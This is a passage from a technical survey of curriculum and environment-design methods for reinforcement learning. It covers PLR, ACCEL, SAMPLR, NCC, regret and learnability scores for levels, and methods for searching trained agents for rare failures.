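In CarRacing, robust PLR clearly beat PLR despite making half as many gradient updates. In the mazes, its lead was small compared with the variation between runs. When the researchers doubled its training to match PLR's number of gradient updates, its return rose to 0.7 and the difference became statistically significant. Its maze students learned to approximately follow the right-hand wall.

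AttentionAgent, an earlier agent with a more elaborate network and over 400 times as much training experience, averaged 477 on the circuits. It outscored robust PLR's students on 10 of the 20 but scored −192 on the American circuit, where they averaged 381. Its figures come from a single training run.

The comparisons give each method the same number of training steps, which favours replay because its steps take longer. A maze run took about 100 hours with PLR, 40 with random levels and 160 with PAIRED. In the computing time of one PLR run, a developer could train on random levels for two and a half times as many steps.

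REPAIRED combines replay with PAIRED. PAIRED's generator replaces the random sampler, and the protagonist and the antagonist each have their own buffer. The two agents train on replayed levels and play newly generated ones only to measure regret. Both teachers in this game maximise regret, so in theory the equilibrium policy satisfies minimax regret whatever the mixture. REPAIRED beat PAIRED on both tasks, but in CarRacing it did worse than training on random tracks.

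Random search with a good filter therefore beat a trained generator. Jiang and colleagues suggest that regret may depend on only a few features of a level, so that random sampling finds high-regret levels often enough. The result is limited to PAIRED as they trained it. Mediratta and colleagues later repaired PAIRED, and their version outperformed robust PLR in CarRacing.

### Editing levels with ACCEL

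A random sampler starts from nothing every time. If a maze with a long, winding corridor proves useful, PLR can replay that maze but cannot make another like it. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues addressed this in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* with ACCEL, short for Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels. Its main loop has four steps:

1. Replay a high-scoring level from the buffer and train the student on it.
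2. Make a few small random changes to the level. In a maze, this means adding or removing blocks or moving the goal. In BipedalWalker, it means changing the terrain parameters.
3. Let the student play the edited level without training on it, and score the result.
4. Update the original level's score, and store the edited level if its own score is high enough.

ACCEL relies on similar levels having similar regret, so that editing one useful level can produce others. This is not always true in a maze, where adding a single block can close the only route to the goal. But a failed edit does little harm, because the student trains on an edited level only if the level scores high enough to enter the buffer. The three mazes with similar opening views, described earlier, came from ACCEL's edits.

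ACCEL produced the 53% success rate on 51 × 51 mazes mentioned earlier. Robust PLR came second with 25%, and students from the other methods failed. Each attempt could last more than 5,000 steps. Successful students approximately followed the left-hand wall, a rule that works in any maze whose walls are all connected.

In BipedalWalker with five terrain parameters, the researchers compared ACCEL with robust PLR and with ALP-GMM, which favours terrain on which the student's return is changing fastest. These are the shares of test terrains that the students crossed successfully:

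| Test terrain | Robust PLR | ALP-GMM | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pits only | 20% | 58% | 61% |
| Standard mix of obstacles | 21% | 20% | 65% |
| Extreme | 1% | 2% | 12% |

The extreme terrains combined tall stumps, wide pits and very rough ground. ACCEL's relative lead on these terrains was large, but its students still failed on 88% of them. On pits alone, its advantage over ALP-GMM was within the margin of error.

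### How ACCEL compares with POET

The thresholds for extreme terrain come from POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), which Rui Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019. POET evolves many pairs of one terrain and one agent that trains on it. It creates new terrains by mutating old ones and keeps only those on which the return is between 50 and 300, limits that its designers set by hand. It also gives a bonus for unusual terrain. POET produces a collection of specialists, while ACCEL trains a single student for the full range of terrain.

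ACCEL needed no novelty bonus or hand-set limits on the return to fill a growing part of its buffer with extreme terrain. In the eight-parameter version of the task, it solved terrain about as difficult as POET's after 2.07 billion simulation steps, which is less than 0.5% of POET's total by the more cautious of two figures in the paper.

This comparison is mainly about the terrain each method produced. To compare skill, the researchers recreated six extreme settings that POET's agents had solved. ACCEL's students had low success rates on them, although nine of the ten succeeded at least once in 100 attempts on at least one setting. Their task was harder than POET's because each attempt used a new random terrain with the same parameters, while a POET agent had trained on one fixed terrain. Parker-Holder and colleagues accept that a specialist may solve terrain that their student cannot. They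 also expect specialists to do badly elsewhere, which is plausible, but they did not run POET's agents on the wider tests.

### Starting with simple levels

ACCEL also differs from PLR by starting with empty rooms or gentle terrain instead of random samples. To separate the effects of editing and the simple start, the researchers compared plain replay, replay with editing of random levels, and the full method. Editing alone improved results, but in BipedalWalker the simple start mattered more. Most random samples from the walker's level space are probably too hard to teach an untrained student anything.

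Part of ACCEL's success therefore comes from the designer's knowledge of which levels are easy. Which levels are easy is obvious for mazes and terrain, but not for every task. In hide-and-seek, for example, an easy level may need a complicated layout with plenty of places to hide.

PATH, a 2026 method introduced in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, makes more use of such knowledge. It arranges levels in a graph, with an arrow from each level to slightly harder versions of it. Training follows many paths through the graph at once. A path moves to a harder level only when the student's average return passes a threshold, and restarts from an easy level if the student fails too many times. After enough paths end, a second phase concentrates on levels with high estimated regret and starts several new paths from the ones the student masters.

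PATH's students solved an average of 98% of ten hand-designed mazes, compared with about 80% for both ACCEL and PLR. On random terrain from the full eight-parameter walker space, they solved 11%, compared with 4% for ACCEL and 2% for PLR. The second phase never began in the mazes, so PATH achieved its result there without using regret scores. Because ACCEL also started from empty rooms and made similar edits, PATH's higher maze score suggests that waiting for the student to master a level before making it harder can matter more than estimating regret well.

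For the walker, the second phase began after about 8,000 of the 20,000 updates, and the two phases together produced better results on random terrain than either alone. Each update in the second phase took almost twice as long. Unlike PLR, PATH also needs an ordering of levels and a return that counts as mastery.

### Choosing levels and opponents together

In a two-player game, the difficulty of a level also depends on the opponent. *MAESTRO* (Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues, 2023) extends robust PLR to this case by storing past copies of the student as opponents, each with its own level buffer. The student trains most often against the opponent whose buffer holds the level with the highest regret. In a small example, choosing the level and the opponent separately, each by its average regret, gives a pair with a regret of 0.4, although the highest regret of any pair is 0.6. The researchers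 tested the method in a laser-tag game and two-car racing, with unfamiliar levels and opponents. Its students did better than those from six combinations of existing curricula, and on average they also beat specialists that had trained only on the test level.

### When a curriculum teaches the wrong odds

A curriculum that favours difficult levels also distorts the frequency of chance events, as in the T-mazes. Suppose 5% of road sections are icy and ice is twice as likely as dry road to look dark. By Bayes' rule, a dark patch is icy about 10% of the time. If the curriculum puts ice on half the sections, a dark patch is icy 67% of the time during training, and the student may learn to drive slowly over every dark patch. This problem arises only when something important is hidden from the student. If the student could see the ice, it could drive slowly on ice and fast elsewhere, however often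 each came up in training.

*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates the problem with a simple choice. The student crosses up to eight rooms and then eats an apple or a banana without knowing which is correct. The apple is correct 70% of the time and earns 3 when correct, while the banana is correct 30% of the time and earns 10 when correct. Always choosing the banana is best, earning an average of 3.0 compared with 2.1 for the apple.

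Robust PLR kept changing which fruit was usually correct to raise regret, and its students did worst. Students trained on random levels saw the true odds but rarely learned to cross all the rooms, and their return levelled off at about 1.0. Students did best when the curriculum chose the rooms but the correct fruit was drawn at its true frequency.

This repair works here because the correct fruit affects only the final reward. Ice also affects what happens along the way, and a driver needs practice on it. If ice always appears at its true frequency, the curriculum cannot provide extra practice. SAMPLR, short for Sample-Matched PLR, gets around this by using a second simulator:

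1. The student reaches some point on a track that the curriculum picked and chooses an action.
2. The second simulator copies the car's exact position and motion. It then redraws the hidden ice from its true probabilities, given what the student has experienced so far.
3. The second simulator carries out the action, and the student learns from the resulting reward and next state.
4. The original episode continues on the original track.

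Jiang and colleagues tested the method in CarRacing with invisible patches of ice on which the car could neither accelerate nor brake. In training, the true distribution put ice on about 6% of tiles on average. The table gives returns on the Formula 1 circuits. The column "Fixed odds" is for robust PLR with ice drawn at its true frequency:

| Ice on the test circuits | Random tracks | Robust PLR | Fixed odds | SAMPLR |
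|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% of tiles | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR did best on very icy circuits and did no worse under normal conditions. Robust PLR unexpectedly skewed training away from ice, so its students met less of it than students trained on random tracks. The researchers think this happened because cars earn more reward on dry tracks, which also makes regret larger there. A curriculum that favours difficult levels can therefore leave out the hazard a developer worries about.

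The researchers tested SAMPLR under ideal conditions, since they knew the true distribution of ice and could copy the simulator's state exactly. A developer who had to learn either from data would introduce errors that this test does not measure.

### Convergence without assuming an equilibrium

The guarantees for PLR, REPAIRED, ACCEL and MAESTRO, like PAIRED's, hold only at an equilibrium that training may never reach. If training cycles instead of converging, the theorems do not apply to the finished student.

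Monette and colleagues answered this objection by changing the game so that an existing convergence theorem applies. In their method, NCC (for "nonconvex-concave"), the teacher is a list of probabilities y₁, …, y_N, one for each stored level. If the student has parameters x and a score sᵢ(x) on level i, training solves

min over x, max over y of Σ yᵢsᵢ(x) − α Σ yᵢ log yᵢ.

The second term is the entropy of the teacher's choices multiplied by a constant α. Without it, the teacher would put all its probability on the highest-scoring level, and a tiny change in the scores could make it jump to another. The entropy term makes the teacher's best response unique, and makes it change smoothly with the scores. For two levels with scores of 0.6 and 0.5 and α = 0.1, the best response is to sample the first about 73% of the time and the second about 27%.

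NCC also gives the teacher a much higher learning rate than the student. The teacher can then stay close to its best response while the student changes slowly, so the student in effect minimises a single function, F(x), the highest value the teacher can achieve against it.

The theorem states that, for any ε above zero, training finds a student at which the gradient of F is smaller than ε. For small ε, the number of iterations grows at most in proportion to 1/ε⁴, so halving ε can take 16 times as many iterations. The theorem holds when the set of levels is finite, rewards are bounded, and the network's outputs change smoothly with its weights. The student must also give every action at least a small probability, and the teacher must do the same for every level.

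This result is weaker than minimax regret. A small gradient means that no small change to the student would help much, but a very different student might still do far better. The result covers only the stored levels, and it applies to the best student found during training, which may not be the last. The score must also be regret or negative return. Learnability does not qualify, because a student that maximises its return is not directly minimising learnability.

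The experiments depart from the proof in several ways:

| | Proof | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Stored levels | Fixed | Often replaced by new levels with higher scores |
| Student's training | One plain policy-gradient step at a time | PPO |
| Score | Regret or negative return | Often learnability |
| Step sizes | Fixed | Adjusted automatically |

Monette and colleagues dropped some theoretical requirements because they made the results worse. For XLand-Minigrid, a set of grid worlds with varied rules and tasks, they list α as 0, which removes the entropy term the proof depends on.

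In ordinary mazes, where the program could calculate exact regret, NCC with regret outperformed earlier methods, most clearly on the levels where students did worst. In XLand-Minigrid, students trained with NCC solved considerably more tasks than those trained with earlier methods, but only when the score was learnability. In Craftax, a survival game, NCC with a version of learnability beat the best earlier replay method. A simpler method did about as well with the same score, so the gain may come from the score rather than from how NCC chooses levels.

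### Keeping the student able to learn

Choosing good levels doesn't help if the student's network gradually loses the ability to learn from them. Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula*, using Kinetix, a large collection of two-dimensional physics tasks in three sizes. Under PLR, the network's weights kept growing. On the largest tasks, its value function also became worse at ranking situations by how well they would turn out, and its internal representations became less varied. PLR uses the same value function to score levels, so damage to it can also affect the curriculum. On these tasks, PLR kept giving high scores to levels that the student rarely solved.

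The researchers then changed the student but not the curriculum rule. They capped the size of the network's weights and trained the value function to predict probabilities for a set of value ranges instead of a single number. These changes improved results at every task size, with no extra experience, for PLR, ACCEL, random levels, and a method that selects levels by learnability. On large tasks, capping the weights alone did about as well. The improvement with random levels suggests that at least part of the problem is common to reinforcement learning in general.

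The difference grew when the researchers extended PLR's training on small tasks from 2 billion to 5 billion steps. The ordinary student's return fell, while the stabilised student's kept rising. In another test, the students trained on small tasks, then medium ones, then small ones again. The stabilised student kept more of its progress on medium tasks than the ordinary one, which lost much of it.

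Obando-Ceron and colleagues do not claim to have found the cause, and they tested only PPO in Kinetix. But their results matter when comparing curricula, since a method may look weak because its student has stopped learning. Limiting the weights, which helps in practice, is also one way to meet the smoothness condition in NCC's convergence proof.

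## Scoring levels: how to estimate regret and what to use instead

Replay methods need a score for every level they might store. In theory that score should be regret, V*(θ) − V(π, θ). V(π, θ) is easy to estimate by letting the student play the level. V*(θ) is the return of the best policy for that level, and finding it would mean solving a separate reinforcement-learning problem for each of thousands of levels. In a plain maze, a program can calculate the best return from the shortest route, but few environments are that simple. PAIRED substitutes the antagonist's return for V*(θ). Replay methods usually have only the student's episodes and value function.

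### Two standard estimates

PLR originally scored a level by the value function's average absolute error. Jiang and colleagues argued that this score does not generally correspond to regret and can favour erratic policies in the long run, so they proposed two replacements.

Positive value loss (PVL) counts only the cases in which an episode went better than the value function predicted. Let V(sₜ) be the predicted return from step t onwards. The one-step error is

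δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

and the advantage estimate Aₜ adds up the errors from step t to the end of the episode, giving later ones less weight:

Aₜ = Σ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ, for k from t to T.

The score is PVL = (1/T) Σ max(Aₜ, 0). The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later errors count towards Aₜ. At λ = 1, Aₜ is the return the student got from step t onwards minus the return it predicted. An unexpectedly good result is evidence that the student can do better than it usually does. But PVL uses only what the current policy achieves, so it cannot reflect a return that the student has never come close to.

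Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) uses the student's best result so far on the level, R_max:

MaxMC = (1/T) Σ (R_max − V(sₜ)).

One early success therefore keeps counting even if the student later forgets how to repeat it. The formula suits tasks where the reward comes at the end. In CarRacing, the student has already collected part of its reward by step t, so Jiang and colleagues compare R_max only with V(s₀), the prediction at the start. For robust PLR, they used MaxMC in the mazes and PVL in CarRacing.

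Both scores go wrong when the value function does. Suppose that success is worth 1, failure is worth 0, there is no discounting, λ = 1, and the predicted value stays constant until the episode ends:

| Level | Predicted value | True regret | MaxMC | Average PVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Solved half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Solvable but never yet solved | 0.1 | Near 1 | −0.1 | 0 |
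| Impossible | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |

The student has nothing left to learn from the mastered level, yet that level ranks above the third, where the student has the most to gain. Neither score distinguishes the third level from an impossible one. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a generator using these scores may also favour levels on which the student did badly through bad luck, because both scores rely on incomplete information about the student's performance.

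### Do the scores find useful levels?

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) checked the scores against what a student could actually do. Their test environment, JaxNav, simulates a wheeled robot that must reach a goal without hitting anything. The robot senses its surroundings with a laser scanner and controls its speed and turning continuously, so it resembles a real robot more closely than the maze student does.

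The researchers ran their best student trained using PLR with MaxMC on random levels. From these they collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly over ten bands of success rate between 0 and 1. They then had the student play each of these levels again in ten parallel runs of 512 steps and averaged the scores.

MaxMC did not correlate with learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. It had a slight positive correlation with success rate, even though regret on a solvable level falls as success rises. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but its scores varied so much that it often ranked levels the student had already mastered alongside useful ones. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value function caused these poor scores, because a robot that sees little of its surroundings cannot predict its return accurately.

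That study used a single student in a single environment. The contents of the level buffers point the same way, however. These are averages over training, from three runs per method:

| Levels | Mean learnability | Mean success rate |
|---|---|---|
| PLR's buffer, PVL | 0.01 | 85% |
| PLR's buffer, MaxMC | 0.02 | 84% |
| ACCEL's buffer, PVL | 0.01 | 94% |
| ACCEL's buffer, MaxMC | 0.01 | 97% |
| Random levels | 0.01 | 69% |
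| Levels selected by learnability | 0.22 | 59% |

The highest possible learnability is 0.25. By this measure, the levels that the replay methods scored and stored were hardly more useful than random levels, and the student solved them more often.

### Sampling for Learnability

Georgios Tzannetos and colleagues proposed scoring levels by p(1 − p) in 2023. Here p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and gives the student something to reinforce, and 1 − p is the room left for improvement. They showed that, for two simple kinds of learner, picking the level with the highest p(1 − p) gives the largest expected improvement at each training step.

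| Success rate p | Learnability p(1 − p) | Regret if the level is solvable, 1 − p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Rutherford and colleagues built a training method around this score, called Sampling for Learnability (SFL). With their default settings, it works as follows:

1. Generate 5,000 random levels.
2. Let the student play each level for 2,000 steps without training on it, starting a new episode whenever one ends, and record its success rate p.
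3. Calculate p(1 − p) and keep the 1,000 levels with the highest values.
4. Train for 50 updates. Each update uses 256 levels, half of them drawn uniformly from the stored set and half newly generated.
5. Discard the stored set and return to step 1.

SFL does not use the value function to choose levels, so errors in it cannot distort the selection. However, step 2 requires extra play, because a replay method can score a level from one episode, while SFL needs more to estimate a success rate. In JaxNav, each pass through step 2 takes 10 million simulation steps, while the 50 updates that follow use about 6.6 million. This added surprisingly little time to a JaxNav run, which took 46 minutes with SFL and 42 with ordinary PLR, because a graphics processor can simulate thousands of levels at once and scoring requires no gradient calculations. A slower simulator would make SFL much less attractive.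 Even on fast hardware, Monette and colleagues needed more than nine hours for an SFL run in XLand-Minigrid and less than three for a PLR run.

Students trained with SFL did better than those trained with PLR, ACCEL or random levels in single-robot and multi-robot JaxNav. They also did better than those trained with PLR or random levels in XLand-Minigrid, where ACCEL does not apply. In ordinary mazes, most methods performed about equally on the hand-designed tests, although SFL's students did better on their worst levels than other students did on theirs.

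Rutherford and colleagues swapped the scores between methods to separate the effect of the score from the other differences between SFL and PLR. PLR and ACCEL did better with learnability than with MaxMC, while SFL did worse when it selected levels by PVL. They then tried other formulas that give zero to levels the student always or never solves. One that scored all other levels equally still beat the replay methods in JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid, but by less than p(1 − p) did. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from discarding levels that are always or never solved, and more comes from ranking the rest.

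### Tasks without a clear pass or fail

Learnability requires each attempt to end in success or failure. It also assumes a deterministic environment, because a level whose outcome is pure chance can get the maximum score, as in the T-mazes.

The first restriction is easier to relax. When outcomes are 0 or 1, p(1 − p) is the variance of the return, and variance is also defined for graded outcomes. *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement* (2025) scores tasks by this variance, after rescaling outcomes to between 0 and 1. Its training algorithm already makes a group of attempts at each task, so the score requires no extra attempts. The paper's tasks are all deterministic.

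Variance alone can mislead. Monette and colleagues found that in several environments, students' returns varied a lot on levels where they did very poorly. Their generalised score multiplies the standard deviation of a level's returns, σ_θ, by a bell curve:

score(θ) = σ_θ · N(μ_θ; μ, σ²).

Here μ_θ is the student's mean return on the level, μ is the average of those means over the buffer, σ is their standard deviation, and N is the normal density. Suppose μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.2. A level whose returns have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 scores about five times as high as one whose returns have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, although the second level's returns are more variable. The formula defines medium difficulty relative to the buffer, so a buffer full of easy levels would shift the peak of N towards easy levels.

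### Maximised negative advantage

Mead and colleagues went back to estimating regret. They argue that PVL measures the wrong kind of surprise, because it counts results that are better than the student expected, and a difficult level usually turns out worse. Their score, maximised negative advantage (MNA), is based on a lower bound on regret.

Assume for now that the environment is deterministic and that V gives the exact expected return of the current policy. After an episode with states s₀, s₁, … and rewards r₀, r₁, …, another policy could repeat the student's first t actions and then behave as the student normally does. It would earn

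Bₜ = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵗ⁻¹rₜ₋₁ + γᵗV(sₜ).

The best policy earns at least as much as the best of these alternatives, so

regret ≥ max(B₀, B₁, …, B_T) − V(s₀).

Suppose the predicted value is 0.4 at the start of a maze, 0.7 at a junction and 0.1 after a wrong turn, with no reward along the way and no discounting. Walking to the junction and then acting as usual is worth 0.7, so the student's regret is at least 0.3.

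A learned value function makes mistakes, and a single overestimate anywhere in the episode would inflate the maximum. Mead and colleagues therefore look only n steps ahead. To rely less on the prediction at the start, they also replace V(s₀) with Bₙ, which includes the rewards the student really received:

G⁽ⁿ⁾ = max(B₀, …, Bₙ) − Bₙ.

In the example, looking two steps ahead gives 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. The result is large when the student reaches a promising position and then squanders it. It depends heavily on the predictions when the horizon is short and on luck when the horizon is long, so the score averages over horizons with weights (1 − λ)λⁿ, then over every starting step in the episode.

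An impossible level can still score highly at this point, because an overoptimistic value function makes it look as if the student could have done better. The final step therefore sets the score to zero for any level the student has never solved.

A simplified case makes it easier to compare the scores. Let the student succeed with probability p, and let the predicted value v stay constant until the outcome. Without discounting, and with λ close to 1, the averages are:

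| Score | Average on a level the student has solved at least once |
|---|---|
| True regret | 1 − p |
| MaxMC | 1 − v |
| PVL | p(1 − v) |
| MNA | v(1 − p) |
| Learnability | p(1 − p) |

If the predictions are right, v equals p, so MaxMC gives the true regret, and PVL and MNA both equal learnability on average. PVL and MNA can differ when the predictions are wrong. On a mastered level with a predicted value of 0.8, for example, PVL is 0.2 and MNA is 0. During a real episode the predicted value rises and falls, so MNA can detect a wrong turn halfway through that a success rate would not reveal.

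The rule about unsolved levels has a serious drawback. A solvable level on which the student always fails has regret near 1 but scores 0, so the student has to solve it once by luck before MNA gives it any priority. A student that succeeds in one attempt in 100 has a 90% chance of failing ten attempts in a row. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same criticism of learnability, which is also zero for difficult settings that are feasible but not yet solved.

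### What the new score changes in replay methods

Mead and colleagues put all three regret estimates into PLR and ACCEL without changing anything else. The table shows success rates on hand-designed tests, averaged over eight training runs. In the key mazes, the student must fetch a key and unlock a door. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle.

| Method | Ordinary mazes | Key mazes | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
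| PLR with PVL | 75% | 3% | 13% |
| PLR with MaxMC | 83% | 29% | 36% |
| PLR with MNA | **92%** | 84% | 36% |
| ACCEL with PVL | 87% | 45% | 16% |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 86% | 72% | **51%** |
| ACCEL with MNA | 91% | **90%** | 21% |
| SFL | 88% | 68% | 2% |
| Random levels | 76% | 52% | 0% |

In the key mazes, PLR's students did much worse with PVL or MaxMC than students trained on random levels, and changing only the score to MNA raised their success rate to 84%. Most random mazes in this environment don't require the key, so a score that comes to favour levels the student already solves will remove the few that require it. The score also mattered for DEGen, which builds a maze while the student explores it. When DEGen maximised PVL or MaxMC instead of MNA, its students did no better than those trained on random mazes, and generally did worse.

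The ranking of scoring methods for ACCEL reversed in Sokoban. Most random Sokoban puzzles are impossible, since a single unreachable box makes a puzzle unsolvable, and many of the rest are hard. Mead and colleagues suggest that MaxMC may work better when a large share of the levels with non-zero scores are already difficult. A preference for easier levels might then help. SFL's result of 2% also makes sense if an untrained student solves almost none of the random puzzles, because p(1 − p) is then zero for nearly every level and can't be used to rank them.

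### Better estimates or a different target?

These results may mean that regret is the right target but the estimates are too poor, or that the generator would do better to look for levels the student will learn most from. Researchers are pursuing both ideas.

In *TRACED*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2025) kept regret as the score but tried to estimate it better. They argue that PVL captures errors in the value function but misses errors in the student's picture of how the environment works, so they train a separate network to predict the next state and add its average error to PVL. A second term gives priority to levels where training was followed by a fall in other levels' scores, which they take as a sign that the training transferred. In mazes, students trained with both additions had a mean success rate 22% higher in relative terms than ACCEL's after the same 10,000 updates, and training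 took 6% more computing time. Prediction error is a questionable stand-in for regret because it would stay high in an environment with unpredictable noise, even for a student that was already acting as well as possible.

Learning progress is the target of Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*. Their method makes a trial update on a level, measures how far the policy's weights θ move, and then discards the update. If the update is one gradient step of size α, the weights change by Δθ = α∇J, where J is the training objective on that level. To a first approximation, the improvement is

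ΔJ ≈ ∇J · Δθ = ‖Δθ‖²/α,

so a larger change means more progress. An older score, marginal benefit, compares the student's returns before and after an update, which requires additional episodes and gives noisier results. PACE avoids both problems. On unfamiliar mazes its interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results, was 96.4%, compared with 80.8% for the best earlier method tested.

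Yuan and colleagues describe the derivation as an idealised motivation. In practice, training estimates the gradient from a limited number of episodes, and random error in that estimate also changes the weights. A level whose outcome depends on luck could therefore score highly without improving the student. The approximation also measures progress only on the level itself, and that progress may not carry over to other levels.

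The best evidence for regret comes from experiments that could compute it exactly. In JaxNav, Rutherford and colleagues ran SFL's procedure with 1 − p as the score and allowed only solvable levels. This "perfect regret" method was the only one to match SFL on both the worst-case and the hand-designed tests. Exact regret also worked well for NCC in ordinary mazes, but Monette and colleagues saw no improvement when they used it in PLR, so a better estimate does not help every method.

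The JaxNav result also depends heavily on the solvability check. Without it, the same score did poorly because it prioritised impossible levels. Developers who can check solvability, for example with a route planner, have good reason to use regret, but most developers can't check it.

The evidence for learnability is clearer in XLand-Minigrid. NCC's advantage there depended on using learnability, although its regret version had to use PVL because exact regret was unavailable. Rutherford and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by changing only the formula that SFL applies to the measured success rate. A formula close to regret, which favours levels the student rarely solves, did about as well as p(1 − p) in JaxNav but did poorly in XLand-Minigrid. The opposite formula, which favours levels the student nearly always solves, did much worse in JaxNav but came closest to p(1 − p) in XLand-Minigrid.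 The most useful difficulty evidently depends on the task, and p(1 − p) was the safest choice across these two environments.

Part of the disagreement is about timing. Minimax regret describes what the finished policy should achieve, while learnability describes which levels can improve the student now. A solvable maze that the student always fails matters a great deal for minimax regret, but if every attempt earns zero, the student can't yet learn from practising on it. Training on easier levels may help the student sometimes solve the maze, which raises its learnability above zero. If that never happens, the maze scores zero under both learnability and MNA throughout training, and the finished agent still fails on it.

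## Searching a trained agent for failures

An agent trained with a curriculum can still fail on some levels, such as a solvable maze that it never solved. To find these failures, a developer can freeze the trained agent's weights and search the level space for levels on which it does badly.

### How failure search relates to environment design

Let d(π, θ) measure how badly policy π does on level θ, for example by its regret or its probability of failure. Failure search holds π fixed and solves

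max over θ in Θ of d(π, θ).

Adversarial environment design solves

min over π, max over θ in Θ of d(π, θ).

Failure search and environment design share the same inner maximisation problem, but failure search solves it once, for a finished policy, while environment design must solve it again each time training changes the policy. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) describes the driving version of environment design, in which an inner loop generates dangerous traffic for the current driver and an outer loop trains the driver to cope with it.

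Freezing the agent makes the inner problem easier. During training, a level's score goes out of date as the student learns, and the generator can use only a little computation on each version of the student. Scores measured on a frozen agent stay valid, so a developer can test a promising level many times, average the results and keep refining the level for days.

### Ruling out impossible and far-fetched cases

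A search that selects only for low returns will find unsolvable levels, as a worst-case adversary does. Developers therefore limit the search to levels that are plausible, solvable, or both.

To judge how plausible a failure is, researchers need a probability distribution over what can happen. The search can draw all its candidates from that distribution, or its objective can include a term that favours likely events. To avoid unsolvable levels, researchers can search for high regret instead of low returns.

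Both limits are necessary. A pedestrian could plausibly step out two metres in front of a fast car, but no driver could stop in time, so the crash doesn't reveal a fault in the car's policy. Conversely, a football team may badly misplay a winnable position that never arises in a real match.

### How many random tests a rare failure takes

The simplest search runs the agent on random levels until it fails. If the failure probability is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, n must be at least

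ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

With p = 1/100,000, that is about 300,000 episodes.

Finding a rare failure by random testing can take more episodes than training the agent did. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested simulated humanoids that had to stay standing. After fewer than 300,000 episodes of training, the median agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A developer would need about 330,000 random tests for a 95% chance of seeing it fall at least once.

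The problem is worse with real machines. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company that decides one accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million faultless miles. The company would have to drive its car at least that far to show with reasonable confidence that the car is safe enough.

### Learning to predict failures

Uesato and colleagues reduced the cost by training a network to predict which starting conditions are dangerous. The difficulty is that a good agent hardly ever fails, so its own record contains too few examples to learn from. They therefore used failures from earlier in the agent's training, when it failed much more often:

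1. During training, record the starting condition x of each episode, how far training had progressed, and whether the agent failed.
2. Train the predictor f on these records to estimate the probability of failure.
3. After training, draw many starting conditions from their normal distribution and run the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk.
4. Repeat step 3 until the agent fails.

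The predictor can be useful even if its probabilities are wrong. Suppose the early agent fails 1,000 times as often as the finished one, but the same starting conditions are hardest for both. The predictor may greatly overestimate the finished agent's risk but still rank the starting conditions correctly, and step 3 uses only the ranking.

The researchers compared this method with random testing and with replaying the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. In the driving task, the starting condition was the shape of the track and a failure was a collision with a wall. The table gives the expected number of episodes before the first failure, for the median of five agents:

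| Task | Random tests | Replay of training failures | Learned predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | No help | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 10,000 | 33 |

For the humanoid, the search took six minutes, compared with 77 hours for random testing. Training the predictor took another 70 minutes, so the method was about 60 times as fast overall.

Replay is simpler, but it found no failures for one of the humanoid agents. That agent had learned to handle the exact starting conditions in which it had fallen before, although it still fell in others.

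The learned predictor has a similar weakness, because it can find only failures that resemble those of earlier versions of the agent. If the last stage of training introduces a new kind of failure, the predictor may rate the starting conditions that cause it as safe.

### Keeping the estimate honest

A guided search tests dangerous cases more often than they really occur, so its raw failure rate is too high. Importance weights correct for this. If P(x) is the normal probability of starting condition x and Q(x) is the probability that the search picks it, each failure counts as P(x)/Q(x) failures. After n tests, the estimated failure probability is

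(1/n) Σ cᵢP(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ),

where cᵢ is 1 if test i ended in failure and 0 if it did not. On average, this equals the true failure probability, provided that the search has some chance of picking every starting condition from which the agent can fail.

If an agent fails in 1 episode in 100,000, and all its failures come from a risky group that makes up 1 in 1,000 starting conditions, then it fails 1% of the time within that group. A search that identifies the group needs only about 300 tests there for a 95% chance of finding a failure. To guard against mistakes, the developer also runs 300 tests on the other starting conditions.

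The 600 tests produce about three failures, a raw rate of 1 in 200. But half the tests come from the risky group, compared with 1 in 1,000 in normal use, so each failure counts as only 1/500 of a failure. The estimated failure rate is 3 × (1/500)/600, or 1 in 100,000, which matches the true rate. Sampling from normal use would take about 300,000 episodes to produce three failures.

If the agent can also fail outside the risky group, the estimate becomes unreliable. A failure there has a weight of about 2, so a single such failure in 600 tests would raise the estimate to about 1 in 300. When these failures are very rare, most sets of 600 tests will miss them and give an estimate that is slightly too low, but an occasional set will include one and give an estimate that is far too high.

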